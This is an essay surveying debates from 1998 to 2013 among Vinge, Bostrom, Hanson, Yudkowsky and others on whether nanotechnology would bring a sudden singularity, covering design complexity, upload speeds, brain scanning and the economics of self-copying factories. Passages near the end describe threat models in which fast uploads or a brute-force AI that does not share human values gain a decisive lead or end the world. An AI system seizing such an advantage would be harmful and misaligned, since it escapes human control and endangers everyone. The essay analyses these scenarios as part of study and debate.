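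He did take the possibility seriously at the time. He ranked several futures during the email discussion that September, putting a very abrupt singularity first and a failure to manage complexity second. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, returned to Murphy's Counterpoint in a scenario called "Legacy Software Forever", in which programmers mostly either dig through old code or reinvent it. In the scenario, hardware eventually levels off too, because research in physics and materials science gets stuck on the same problems.

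By 2007 Vinge had extended the scenario to assemblers. In his "Age of Failed Dreams", large software projects fail so badly that customers stop wanting faster computers, and manufacturers stop improving them well before they reach any physical limit. People never manage to design general assemblers, which Vinge now listed among the advances that would depend on something like artificial intelligence for their greatest success. In the 1998 exchange, by contrast, people have assemblers but cannot think of enough to do with them. Vinge still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe.

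### Designing a spaceship in a garage

Foresight Institute's *Confronting Singularity* (2000), the programme for a weekend meeting in Palo Alto, lists a session on complexity led by the nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall. The session notes suggest that mature nanotechnology would make building a spaceship in your garage as feasible as building a wagon in a barn was for your great-great-grandfather, but Hall asked whether you would be able to design it.

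Most people could download a finished design, but somebody would still have to create it and later improve it. Engineers already needed a lot of help from software to design a microprocessor, and Hall asked whether the same methods would work for systems many orders of magnitude more complex. For something as complicated as a living body, we couldn't even write down everything we wanted the design to do.

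One of the two ways Hall considered around the problem is to let designs evolve. A computer generates many variants, keeps the best and varies them again, so the engineer only has to recognise a good result. A reply to Brown on the Extropians list, also headed *Challenge of Design Complexity*, defended this approach by pointing out that living things, which nobody designed, are more complex and robust than anything engineers have made. Nanotechnology would make the necessary computation cheap, so human engineers need not be a bottleneck.

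But evolved designs are hard to check. Hall wondered whether people could ever verify the ones they most needed to trust, such as machines for repairing cells. Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, thought evolution would be too slow for some jobs, such as spaceship control systems, and too risky for others, such as heart transplants. In natural evolution, most prototypes die. A hospital couldn't accept that, so it would need either very accurate simulations or long trials.

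The other way is to assemble new designs from parts that are already tested and understood. Engineers routinely do this, and it may be the best practical answer to Hall's question. He thought a market in such parts would help, but wondered whether the patent and copyright laws of the time would allow one. Reuse saves less work when the parts affect each other, since a pump and a valve that are each reliable alone can still fail when connected.

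Hanson objected to the idea that complexity would bring progress to a halt. In his 1998 comment, he wrote that one person can handle only so much complexity, but humanity as a whole has no such limit, and groups already manage systems that no single member understands. This seems right. Teams build airliners, for example, even though no engineer knows every part. That is a good reason to doubt that human design would stop at some level of complexity. But larger teams spend more of their time keeping each other informed, so progress could still become slow and expensive.

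In the same discussion, Sandberg argued that the teams would have to grow because people specialise more narrowly as knowledge accumulates, so a project needs specialists from more fields. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy.

Sandberg therefore doubted that the first people to learn nanotechnology would race far ahead of everyone else. For that to happen, the technology would have to build on itself very quickly while requiring little capital or intelligence from its users, and he found this debatable. People who can make powerful devices do not necessarily know how to use them well, and making something useful might be very hard. He expected nanotechnology to develop fast, as computers had, and to spread quickly to other people, but he was doubtful about what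 a small group could do alone with a garage full of assemblers.

### A ten-month product cycle

Faster manufacturing might not speed up progress very much, because new products must still be designed and tested. Suppose a company takes ten months to bring out each new version of a product, with six months for design and testing and four for manufacturing. If assemblers cut the four months to nothing, each version would still take six months, so the company could bring out new versions at most 10/6, or about 1.7, times as fast.

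Rapid prototyping could also shorten the six months of design and testing. If the engineers spend two of those months thinking, three waiting for prototypes and test equipment, and one running the tests, assemblers would remove seven of the ten months, and the company would work 3.3 times as fast. The figure of 1.7 is correct only if none of the design and testing time is spent waiting for something to be made.

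The argument still holds against this reply if faster manufacturing cannot shorten some of the thinking and testing. That is easy to believe, at least while people do the thinking, and it is enough for Bostrom's conclusion. Progress would become several times faster, but it would not accelerate without limit.

Vinge's prediction of levelling off also depends on the assumption that the remaining work grows as products become more complex. Brown (1998), in *Challenge of Design Complexity*, stated as a general principle that the more advanced a technology is, the more work it takes to improve it. His example was the steep rise in the human effort needed to design successive computer processors.

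Suppose, then, that the first version after assemblers arrive takes three months to develop, and each later version takes 10 percent longer than the one before. After thirteen versions, or about six years, the next one takes more than ten months. The company has much better products by then, but it is improving them no faster than it did before assemblers, and each new version still takes longer than the last.

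If each version instead helps the engineers design the next one in 10 percent less time, the cycles last 3 months, then 2.7, then 2.43, and any number of them takes less than 30 months in total. This is runaway change, even though the manufacturing is the same in both cases. The outcome depends on whether better products help designers more than added complexity hinders them.

A single product could change this balance across the whole economy if it did the designing itself. Robert Bradbury had denied that "nanosantas" would descend on everyone's doorstep as soon as somebody had an assembler. In *Design-ahead*, Sterlynne (2000) replied that somebody might develop a design for artificial intelligence or for uploading that basic assemblers could build. Bostrom had already argued for the uploading possibility in September 1998, shortly after predicting that design problems would prevent a singularity.

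## The case that nanotechnology would soon create superhuman minds

In a September 1998 comment on Vinge's essay, Bostrom wrote that assemblers without superintelligence would bring fast progress but no singularity. On 8 September, he argued on the Extropians list that, once people had assemblers, the singularity would come no later than the first uploads. The two claims are compatible if assemblers would soon lead to superintelligence. People might be too slow to design what assemblers could build, but they could use assemblers to make faster designers.

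Bostrom wanted an argument that would work even if nobody could write a program more intelligent than a person. An accurate copy of a brain would have the abilities of the original whether or not anyone understood them. Bostrom's post is very short, and its steps are roughly these:

1. In the first half of the twenty-first century, people build a general assembler.
2. They use nanotechnology to scan human brains and make uploads.
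3. They also use it to build very fast computers. Drexler had sketched a mechanical one the size of a sugar cube, with a million times the processing power of a brain.
4. The best human minds, running on such computers, experience more than two thousand years in a day. In that time they almost certainly design better computers.
5. The uploads run a molecular laboratory at molecular speeds, so they do not have to wait for people to do their experiments.
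6. Given enough raw materials, the uploads build themselves larger and faster computers, and machines that collect more materials. All this can happen in less than 24 hours.

The uploads could then, if they wished, turn the Earth into computers and launch self-copying space probes.

The 24 hours begin when the first fast uploads start work. The first upload could come years or decades after the first assembler, and the argument sets no limit on that gap. Whether nanotechnology would soon lead to superhuman minds therefore depends mostly on how long the gap is.

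### How fast an upload would think

A million days is about 2,700 years, so the arithmetic in the fourth step is right. At that speed an upload would experience twelve days in a second and 114 years in an hour. But the speed depends on how much computing a brain needs, and estimates of that differ enormously.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, gave a high and a low estimate of the brain's computing power. For the high one, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, to get roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The low one, 10¹⁴, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the retina with computer programs that detect edges in images and scaled the result up to the whole brain. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom added that a simulation as detailed as the one planned by the Swiss Blue Brain project would need about 2 × 10¹⁹.

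Suppose a computer the size of a sugar cube performs 10²⁰ operations a second, a million times the lowest estimate for a brain.

| Operations a second that a brain needs | Speed of the upload | Time it experiences in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 1,000,000 times human speed | about 2,700 years |
| 10¹⁷ | 1,000 times | about 2.7 years |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | 5 times | 5 days |

The owners of a general assembler could make up the difference by building more cubes. Even in the last case, 200,000 cubes would supply enough operations for the full millionfold speed and fill about a fifth of a cubic metre. The cubes would also have to exchange signals quickly, because at a million times human speed, a millisecond of brain activity has to fit into a nanosecond, in which light travels only thirty centimetres. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that memory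 and the connections between processors already limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing power does.

These difficulties would slow the uploads down but not make them useless. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would take 2.7 years to do what Bostrom expected in a day, which is still very fast by historical standards.

### Reading a brain

An assembler needs a design to work from. To copy a brain, someone has to find out where its parts are and what they do, and Bostrom's post does not explain how assemblers would make this possible.

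Bostrom described one method much later, in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. Technicians would freeze a brain, slice it thinly and photograph the slices through an array of microscopes. Software would trace the connections between neurons, and programmers would combine this map with models of how each type of neuron behaves. He thought this would require very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

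Assemblers would help with much of this work. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have complete wiring diagrams only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Images of an entire human brain would take up at least two billion terabytes. Reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original roundworm project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, reconstructing the 10¹¹ neurons in a human brain would cost $10 trillion. Cheap microscopes and cheap memory would lower that figure a great deal, but part of the cost is paying people to correct the software's mistakes.

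Turning the map into a working mind is harder. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm's roughly 300 neurons in 1986, yet models of the animal still reproduce only some of its behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem. Nobody knows which details a faithful copy needs, but candidates include hormones, particular proteins and brain cells other than neurons. Electron microscopes do not record most of this chemistry. If a copied brain did not work, running it a million times faster would not show what was missing.

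Better instruments might make uploading possible. A machine that took a preserved brain apart molecule by molecule could record far more than a microscope does, and tiny sensors in a living brain could record what the neurons were doing. But people would have to design these devices without help from uploads, and they are the kind of complicated medical instruments that Bostrom said would be hugely difficult for people to design even with nanotechnology. This is the weakest point in the argument, because it relies on uploads to solve such design problems.

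In his more recent account, Bostrom also expected cruder, distorted emulations to come before faithful ones, which makes it less likely that the first uploads would be the best human minds in perfect condition. A damaged upload might still be able to do research, but only after somebody repaired it or taught it to repair itself.

### A laboratory that keeps up

The philosopher Max More, another of the 1998 commentators, objected that a very fast mind would still have to do experiments and wait for the results. Bostrom's molecular laboratory is meant to answer this objection, because small machines can move much faster than large ones. According to the Foresight Institute, motions at the nanometre scale are about a million times faster than comparable motions at human scale. Drexler gives a similar figure for chemistry in a passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, where he writes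 that a fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules a second.

For the smallest jobs, the laboratory would keep up with an upload. If an assembler arm places a molecule every microsecond, an upload running a million times faster than a person would see it place one every second, a comfortable pace to follow. Larger jobs would seem very slow. Drexler's assembler takes 1,000 seconds to build another assembler, which would feel like 32 years. The one-kilogram object from *Nanosystems*, which takes just under three hours, would feel like more than three centuries.

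If each experiment requires a new machine the size of an assembler, the uploads can complete only 86 rounds of building and testing a day. But they could build thousands of variants in each round and think for decades between rounds. A company with a ten-month product cycle would need about 72 years for the same number of rounds. In a day, the uploads could therefore do less than 2,700 years of ordinary research but possibly more than a human lifetime of it, at least when designing small machines such as computer parts. Drug research would be slower, because the uploads would wait 19,000 years of their own time for a patient who takes a week to respond.

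The uploads would also need a tolerable environment. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, admitted that an earlier version of his argument was "very oversimplified". The outside world would seem a million times slower to such a mind, causing psychological problems and making sensory input hard to interpret. He thought there were better approaches than speeding up a copied brain and leaving it in ordinary reality. A simulated environment is an obvious possibility, though someone would have to program it.

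### How many uploads it would take

Bryan Moss replied to Bostrom on the email list two days later, pointing out that chaos seems to play an important part in the brain and that computers have trouble simulating chaotic systems. This is a good reason to expect an upload to diverge from what the original person would have done, but a weaker reason to expect it to think badly, since a weather simulation can produce realistic storms without getting their dates right. Moss also suggested that an upload might need unconventional hardware that could not run faster than a brain.

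His other objection was that one person, even with unlimited time, probably could not recreate the achievements of a whole society. Bostrom had written of "brains" in the plural, and anyone with one upload could copy it, but a thousand copies of a physicist would all start with the same gaps in their knowledge of chemistry. If Sandberg was right that continued technological development needs at least the population of a small nation, a few geniuses might not be enough to sustain it.

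The hardware for a small nation of uploads would not be a great obstacle. A million computers the size of sugar cubes would fit into a cubic metre, though they would need a lot of power and cooling. Finding and scanning enough people with different skills would be much harder. A few hundred specialists, each copied thousands of times and given centuries to study, might be a reasonable substitute, but no one has tested whether a civilisation could run that way.

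### Artificial intelligence from cheap computing

In his comment on Vinge's essay, Bostrom described another route that did not require scanning a brain. He wrote that nanotechnology should make it easy to build hardware more powerful than the brain, and that people could then create artificial intelligence with neural networks or genetic algorithms or, less probably, through traditional programming. Genetic algorithms evolve programs by the same trial and selection that Hall considered for designs. Like neural networks, they use computing power in place of some of the understanding a programmer would otherwise need.

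Assemblers would make it practical to attempt to create a mind a great many times. Suppose each candidate mind needs twenty years of experience before anyone can judge it. On the sugar cube described above, those twenty years would take about ten minutes if a brain needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, or a week if it needs 10¹⁷. A cubic metre of these cubes could run a million candidates at once.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom argued that such a search might need fairly little information from neuroscience. When researchers redirected visual signals to the part of a newborn ferret's brain that normally handles hearing, that part became sensitive to visual features. People who lost their sight early in life can use the visual part of the brain to read Braille. Much of the cortex therefore seems to be a general learning device that organises itself. If so, programmers would need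 its learning rules and a suitable starting structure, and the system would learn the rest from experience. Bostrom recognised that the search would be much harder if each human ability depended on its own complicated, inherited circuitry.

Giving the machine experience could also be a problem. Bostrom expected it to learn as a child does, by interacting with adults and the objects around it, but adults cannot talk a million times faster to keep up with it. The designers would have to teach it from recordings, text or simulations, or let it learn slowly.

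Bostrom's intuition was that, with adequate hardware, these methods would succeed fairly soon, "perhaps as little as a few years", though he said there was no way to be sure. If the software proved very hard, the first superintelligences might be uploads. If uploading was not yet possible either, the singularity would be delayed until one of the two problems was solved.

We can partly test Bostrom's guess, because hardware has reached his estimates without assemblers. An IBM supercomputer had passed his lower estimate, 10¹⁴ operations a second, by 2005, when he noted that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence. Human-level intelligence did not arrive in the next few years either. Supercomputers passed his higher estimate, 10¹⁷, in about 2018, and neural networks have since improved very quickly, so his guess looks better if that estimate is the relevant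 one. Bostrom was also too pessimistic about backpropagation, a standard way of training neural networks. He thought it scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons, but engineers now use it to train networks with many billions of connections.

### The replies in 1998

Hanson explained on 11 September that he had not responded to Bostrom's uploading argument because Vinge "explicitly disavows it". Hanson was trying to keep the discussion on Vinge's version of the singularity. Hal Finney, another member of the list, replied that Vinge's own novel *Marooned in Realtime* seemed to reach a singularity by linking human minds together, without advanced artificial intelligence.

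Vinge replied to the list on 16 September that he did not think he had "written off Nick's upload scenario", though he allowed that Hanson might remember his statements better than he did. He thought uploading had a special advantage because it avoided most people's reasons for thinking machine intelligence impossible. But in its most conservative form, it would produce only weak superhumanity. The uploads would think faster without becoming much greater in themselves, and even if they were immortal, their original blueprint would still limit them. To outsiders, however, "a form of superhumanity would exist".

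Eliezer Yudkowsky, then an enthusiastic advocate of building superhuman artificial intelligence, called the uploading argument a "least-case argument", meaning that it shows how much could change even if minds only became faster. He expected improvements in the quality of thought to matter more than speed. He also estimated that he could build a machine with superhuman scientific ability within five years, given as much computing power as a human brain and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

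This minimum case is useful, but it is a minimum only for what happens after uploading works. If scanning turns out to be harder than writing an intelligent program, uploads will be neither the earliest nor the safest path to a singularity.

Vinge's reply also shows that Bostrom in effect concedes that superhuman minds would carry through the change nanotechnology starts. Nanotechnology supplies the scanners, the computers and the laboratory, but the uploads do the design work that would have slowed people down. Even someone who does not count fast human minds as superhuman could not credit the change to ordinary engineers with assemblers.

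### Total Nano Domination

Ten years later, in *Total Nano Domination* (2008), part of a long debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky considered what nanotechnology could do before such minds existed. He asked whether a group with a small lead in nanotechnology could pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

Most inventors cannot do this because they depend on everyone else. Yudkowsky's example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who had to buy chips and electricity from other companies however good his software was. If a firm produces 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own research speeds up its overall progress by half a percent. A nanofactory's owners would depend on others much less, because atoms are, in effect, perfectly machined spare parts and the factory could make solar cells for its own power. The owners could therefore keep more of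 the benefit of each improvement and use it to make the next.

Yudkowsky then imagined a hundred groups racing to build self-copying machines, with one succeeding a week before the others. Freitas had calculated that some such machines could spread across the Earth in two days, but that would not give the winners a way to govern anyone. To conquer the world, they would need weapons or surveillance devices, which somebody would have to design. A country is also unlikely to achieve self-replication all at once. A machine might make 50 percent of its own parts, then 90, then 99, and still need an expensive chip from outside. Meanwhile, the country's rivals would be making similar progress, and they would still have their nuclear missiles.

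His main reason for thinking that nanotechnology might arrive gradually was that engineering would still be difficult "even after all manufacturing is solved". He thought that Drexler had been properly cautious throughout *Nanosystems* except about debugging, where Drexler assumed that any failing part would fail immediately, visibly and without side effects. Programmers already control every bit in a computer, but making the bits do what they want still takes an immense amount of work.

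Yudkowsky did not find this entirely reassuring. If factories could rebuild everything at once, and a laboratory reported a battery 50 percent better than existing ones, a defence ministry might have five minutes to work out what its rivals' weapons could now do. He was not confident that society would survive even the expectation that nanotechnology was about to arrive.

Uploads would make the race far less stable. Suppose that several countries have mature nanotechnology and one of them gets working uploads a day before the others, whose uploads still have seizures and memory faults. The first uploads run at ten thousand times human speed, so an hour gives them more than a year to repair and improve themselves. If they reach a hundred thousand times human speed, the next hour gives them eleven years. By the time the other countries have working uploads, the leader may be centuries ahead.

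Yudkowsky made the same comparison by imagining machines sent back in time. If someone sent a modern computer to 1950, its owner probably could not use it to take over the world, because nobody there could manufacture more of them. The owner of a nanofactory with a library of finished designs would not need suppliers, and might succeed. If the factory also came with a single upload inside it, the owner would not need outside researchers either, and Yudkowsky thought "the world might end in five minutes or so". For a mind running a million times faster than a person, five minutes is nine and a half years.

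Hanson asked whether the one-day lead depended on factories that could make everything on site and double their output in much less than a day. Yudkowsky replied that production was not the main point, because about a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity should be enough to run many uploads. Hanson also reprinted part of an older essay expressing doubt that factories would ever be so self-sufficient.

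Yudkowsky did not believe his own upload story. Like Bostrom, he expected cheap computing to lead to artificial intelligence, but he expected a much worse outcome. He thought someone would use the enormous computing power of nanocomputers to create an artificial intelligence by brute force, that it would not share human values, and that the world would end soon afterwards.

### Which would come first

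In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom expected nanotechnology and superhuman intelligence each to lead quickly to the other. Nanotechnology would let people build fast structural copies of the best human brains and then add more neurons and connections, and a superhuman intelligence could tell people how to build nanotechnology.

A superintelligence without assemblers would have to develop them with ordinary laboratory equipment and would spend much of its time waiting for experiments. People with assemblers but no superintelligence would have the equipment to build one, but would lack either the software or the necessary knowledge of the brain. Artificial intelligence has since advanced a long way on conventionally made chips, while nobody has built a general assembler. If anything, this suggests that superintelligence would come first.

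The order in which the technologies for uploading arrive also matters. In his reply to Yudkowsky, *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson called brain emulation the largest technological disruption he could foresee. If scanning and models of brain cells were ready well before computers were cheap enough, he expected uploads to replace human workers gradually as the cost of computing fell. But if the last breakthrough in modelling came when computers were already very cheap, the group that made it could suddenly become enormously rich. Yudkowsky agreed that uploads running at a hundredth of human speed would give their owners no special advantage.

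Assemblers make a sudden arrival of superhuman minds more likely because they would make computing cheap, possibly before anyone had learned to model a brain. Computing power may also be coming first with conventional chips. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, large clusters of graphics processors have already run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, although with very simplified neurons, while scanning a whole human brain is still far out of reach.

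## The case from economics for gradual change

Hanson was more interested in how assemblers would affect an economy that still had to employ human designers than in uploads, which would replace them. In *Down and Out in Nanoland*, an early newsgroup post, Hanson (1990) expected total wealth to increase tremendously and nearly everyone to live much better until uploads arrived. Uploads could copy themselves cheaply, so some would multiply faster than wealth grew, and the typical copy might end up close to poverty.

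In *The Singularity and Nanotechnology*, Hanson (1996) asked how quickly the wealth would come. He replied to Clemmensen that feedback implies change at some speed, but not necessarily a high one. Imagining, designing, testing and marketing products all take time, and he thought nanotechnology would be especially hard to design.

He set out these doubts systematically in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, a paper for an American government workshop in December 2003. He did not try to settle whether assemblers would work, but he thought the radical scenarios were worth studying because they would matter more if they happened and because they might happen only in part. So he started with a modest claim about manufacturing and added one assumption at a time until he reached the future Drexler described.

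### Five assumptions

Hanson starts with atomic precision, the ability of manufacturers to put some atoms where they want them. In a November draft posted to the email discussion *Social Implications of Nanotech*, he had assumed that this would be cheap and would work for atoms in general. Even without those assumptions, atomic precision could lead to smaller and cheaper computers, better sensors and perhaps tiny medical implants. The consequences would depend on the particular products, and economists would have little to add to what they already say about long-term growth.

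Next he assumes that general plants, factories that can each make many kinds of product, replace most specialised ones. General-purpose computers similarly replaced most special-purpose signal processors, although a special-purpose device could do the same job faster, with fewer transistors and less energy. The general-purpose machines replaced them because mass production made them cheap and because programming one was usually easier than designing a new device.

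A general factory would need similar advantages. Suppose a specialised machine makes a chair for $10 and a general plant makes it for $15. The specialised machine costs $1 million to design and build, while a production plan for the general plant costs $100,000. A manufacturer who expects to sell more than 180,000 chairs would do better with the specialised machine. General plants would do best with products that sell in small numbers or change often, so Hanson expected them to bring more variety and faster changes of model. Clemmensen added in the email discussion that a general plant could also lose to a specialised one if it used much more energy.

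Phoenix thought Hanson was comparing the wrong things. He wrote in his first reply that digital computers can do things analog computers can't, so nobody chooses between them by asking which does the analog computer's job more efficiently. He also imagined a general machine in a convenience store, which sells too many different things, and too few of each, to justify a special machine for any of them. The general machine could probably make an item faster than a lorry could deliver it. Phoenix's reply is convincing for goods that only molecular manufacturing can make, but the choice of how to make an ordinary chair still depends on Hanson's comparison.

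The third assumption is local production, in which small general plants in or near people's homes do most of the manufacturing. These plants would have to run almost without human help, even when something went wrong, because a technician for every home would be too expensive. Hanson expected such automation to be hard to design. Phoenix agreed that it would have to be complete, since people couldn't repair an assembly line five microns long. Clemmensen thought people could do the last stage by hand, as they already do when they cook sophisticated meals at home from simple mass-produced ingredients.

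Local production would remove most of the cost of transport and factory labour. Customers would still pay for energy, materials, waste disposal, marketing, regulation, design and the use of the plant. Hobbyists could design products, as they write software for personal computers. A company that owned the standards for the plants could become as powerful as Intel or Microsoft. Hanson also imagined firms selling a few "lifestyle packages", each costing most of a person's income and covering the designs for their clothes, furniture, food and car.

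The fourth assumption, over-capacity, is that local plants become so fast and cheap that they sit idle most of the time, as home computers do. Hanson noted in his first draft that an ordinary factory with spare capacity can already make one more item cheaply. But owners keep their factories busy, so customers also have to pay for the machines. If the plants were usually idle, design, regulation and marketing would make up most of a product's cost, as they do for software and music.

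Phoenix thought that the way people would have to build the first factories would lead almost automatically to over-capacity. Starting with a device smaller than a micron, they would need about 60 doublings to reach a cubic metre of machinery. At a month per doubling, that takes five years, long enough for someone to develop a better version. A competitor who wanted to finish in one year would need a doubling time of about six days. The owner of such a factory could then double its capacity in about a week, so capacity would rarely be scarce.

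Cheap copying would not make everything free to customers. In July 2000, Hanson predicted that nanotechnology would make most consumer goods more like software, drugs and airline tickets, which companies sell to different people at different prices. Stross (2000), in *Nanotech*, replied that people would have learned the lesson of open-source software by the time nanotechnology arrived, so the market for physical goods need not resemble the software industry of 2000.

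Hanson's last assumption is self-reproduction. The drafts set a limit of a year on the copying time. Phoenix saw no point in discussing that limit because he considered a copying time of one day quite plausible. The published paper says "much less than a year".

Clemmensen did not think self-reproduction was a separate assumption. He argued that anyone who could build a general fabricator would already have the designs for it and for the tools that made it, and that the fabricator could very likely make all of its own parts. It would not have to assemble the copy itself. Hanson agreed, in a reply quoted in Clemmensen's next message, that self-reproduction might come eventually, but said there could be an important delay first because the design problem might be very hard.

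Others on the list divided along the same lines. Curt Adams was almost certain that people would build general plants before self-copying ones, because self-replication is so complex. Eugen Leitl asked how anyone would get from nanograms an hour to kilotons an hour without self-replication. Leitl's point is strong if the first plant is a single molecular machine, but general plants could also develop from 3D printers and other ordinary equipment. Self-copying machines would then enter a world already used to making things locally, so the change would be smaller. Phoenix accepted that such printers might have some of the same effects, but he doubted that splitting the transition into two steps would make it mild.

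### How large a lead, and how sudden

Of the five assumptions, Hanson expected only self-reproduction to give someone a large and sudden advantage. The size of that advantage depends on what production costs just before the first self-copying factory appears. Suppose that factory can make a military drone for $500. If the best existing factories make one for $1 million, the owner of the self-copying factory can make 2,000 drones for what a rival spends on one. If general plants have already cut the cost to $1,000, the owner can make only two for what a rival spends on one.

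How suddenly the advantage appears depends partly on how fast the factory copies itself and how far its owners are ahead of the next group. A one-kilogram factory that doubles every day would, with enough materials and power, become about a million tonnes of factory in a month. If the factory takes a month to copy itself, a group with a month's lead has two kilograms of factory when its rivals get their first kilogram. In the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson added that a lead shrinks when rivals can find out what the leader is doing and copy it. He thought this was the main reason the inventors of farming and industry had not displaced everyone else as completely as the first successful form of life did.

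The drafts mentioned only prior costs and copying time. The published paper adds the supply of designs that can take advantage of the lower costs, which brings Hanson close to Yudkowsky's point that self-copying machines alone would not let anyone conquer the world.

### If manufacturing were free

In his first draft, Hanson wrote that manufacturing accounts for only about 15 percent of the cost of most consumer goods. Manufacturing's share of the whole economy is similar. According to the United Nations' *Industry, innovation and infrastructure*, it was 15.6 percent of world GDP in 2025, about the same as in 2015.

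Suppose all of this manufacturing becomes free overnight, wages included, and the people and equipment it used become equally productive elsewhere. The rest of the economy produced 84.4 percent of world output with 84.4 percent of the resources. It now has all of them, so its output grows by a factor of 1/0.844, or about 18 percent. If people also take 18 percent more manufactured goods, which cost nothing, total output rises by the same proportion. That would be an enormous gain from a single invention, but it equals less than four years of growth at the rate Hanson estimated, with the world economy doubling about every fifteen years.

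The gain is smaller still if nanotechnology makes only the factory equipment free. Hanson estimated that equipment and other physical capital make up about a third of manufacturing costs, or 5 percent of GDP, so eliminating that cost would raise output by about 5 percent.

Phoenix asked why Hanson was not counting labour as a saving. The 18 percent includes factory labour, but Phoenix also listed transport, warehouses and the cost of coping with late deliveries, which firms pay again at each stage of production. Hanson (2000) gave a more generous estimate in *my take on a nanotech-gift economy*, writing that people would still be paying for over 70 percent of what they buy even if manufacturing and design were both free. If the figure is exactly 70 percent, output rises by 43 percent, well short of one doubling.

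Clemmensen thought Hanson had neglected energy. Sunlight and underground heat are spread thinly, so collecting them takes a lot of equipment, and nanotechnology could make the equipment cheap. Hanson put energy at 1 or 2 percent of American GDP. Mike Lorrey calculated just under 3 percent from the country's electricity use. Neither figure would change the result much by itself, although very cheap energy might make new things worth doing.

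The more serious objection is that the main benefit would come from new products. Phoenix expected products that only molecular manufacturing could make, such as diamond-like spacecraft, to take over a large part of the market very quickly. Adams suggested dishwashers that scrub and carpets that roll themselves up. Someone in 1940 could have estimated the value of free arithmetic by adding up clerks' wages and the price of adding machines, but the total would have been a very poor guide to the value of computers.

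This is a good objection to treating 18 percent as a limit, but if it is right, the gain depends on how fast people can design the new products. Hanson warned that designs might cost more if the whole production process had to run without people. Phoenix expected them to cost less, because strong materials and an immense choice of possible designs would allow simple design methods that software could partly automate. Ted Kaehler had argued that design problems would slow the flood of new products to a trickle. Phoenix believed his nanofactory paper was a strong answer, but added that even a trickle might be a big deal. He thought computers were fairly simple products that would be worth a great deal of design work.

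New products could also replace some of the services that make up most of the economy. A household robot that could cook, clean and look after a sick person would save far more than a free saucepan. But it would need software able to do those jobs, which cheap manufacturing does not provide.

### Fast machines and sudden arrivals

Hanson criticised Drexler at more length in *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013), a blog post about *Radical Abundance*. He called Drexler one of his heroes and agreed that physical law allows machines far better than today's. He thought these machines would probably make goods and switch between products much faster than existing factories, and that each additional item would cost little more than the energy, cooling and raw materials used to make it.

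Hanson objected to the timing, because physics can show that a technology is possible without showing when people will have it. He thought Drexler's technical conclusions were consistent with growth continuing at present rates for a few more centuries before reaching the limits of nanotechnology, or at a tenth of those rates for millennia. Similarly, the fact that a modern jet can circle the world quickly doesn't mean that the first country with any industry could have conquered the world.

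Hanson guessed that people had come 10 to 30 percent of the way to full nanotechnology in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no noticeable acceleration. He concluded that there were one to three centuries still to go. At a steady pace, 10 percent in 27 years leaves 243 years and 30 percent leaves 63, so the lower end of his range should be well under a century. The percentages are also hard to interpret, because researchers might spend decades on a tool that looks like a small part of the work and then find that it makes the rest much easier.

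In the passages Hanson quotes, Drexler predicts "an accelerating upward spiral of capabilities". He also notes that competitors usually reach a new level of technology years apart, as they did with nuclear weapons and satellites. Such a gap would matter more with nanotechnology, because the leader could quickly complete the last stages of development and expand production.

Hanson wrote that Drexler gave no argument for a sudden arrival except that the finished technology could do many things quickly. That seems a little unfair to *Engines of Creation*, but the book's arguments are mostly about what happens after the first capable assembler and give little reason to think that the assembler itself is close.

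Hanson could therefore be right that progress toward a general assembler will be gradual, and Drexler right that change will be rapid once one exists. The world might take another century to build one and then change a great deal in the following year. How much it changed would depend on how far a century of intermediate inventions had already lowered costs. Phoenix made a similar point in a later reply on the 2003 list. He thought that if general trends led to something equivalent to molecular manufacturing around 2050, it would not be a big deal, but that if it came between 2010 and 2015, with a flood of products, it would be a very big deal. Those years have passed without a general assembler, so the most disruptive of Phoenix's scenarios did not happen.

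Hanson's guess also extrapolates from research by people. One reader of the post accepted an estimate of a century or two if human minds did the work, but thought it reasonable to expect faster progress if sophisticated machine intelligence played a large part. In that case, machine intelligence would be the reason nanotechnology arrived sooner.

### Dreams of Autarky

In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) argued that futurists routinely expect too much autarky, or economic self-sufficiency, in both factories and space colonies. Until a few centuries ago, most people lived in small groups that made nearly everything they used. Our minds evolved for that life, and he suspected that people unconsciously imagine the future as a collection of such tribes. But the world has become rich through specialization and trade. Specialists who work near each other get much better at their specialities,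 and the gain far outweighs the cost of moving goods around.

Drexler first pictured nanotechnology as tiny machines that wandered the landscape and fed on whatever they found. He later preferred refrigerator-sized factories, but Hanson thought even these were far more independent than any factory we know. Given a design that specified where the atoms go, such a machine would work out how to make the product, control quality, deal with waste and recover from its own errors. Hanson called this "genie" nanotechnology and thought it would require not just precise control of atoms but also artificial intelligence far more advanced than anything available at the time.

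Hanson (2000) raised a similar doubt in *No nanotech before AI*, the year after writing the essay. He granted that a factory could make most of its own parts, including simple computers and machine tools, but did not see why it would then be trivial to turn the design of a bridge into a bridge by throwing some "nanodust" at it. John Clark thought assembly from atoms would need less intelligence than assembly from large parts, because atoms are much simpler to deal with.

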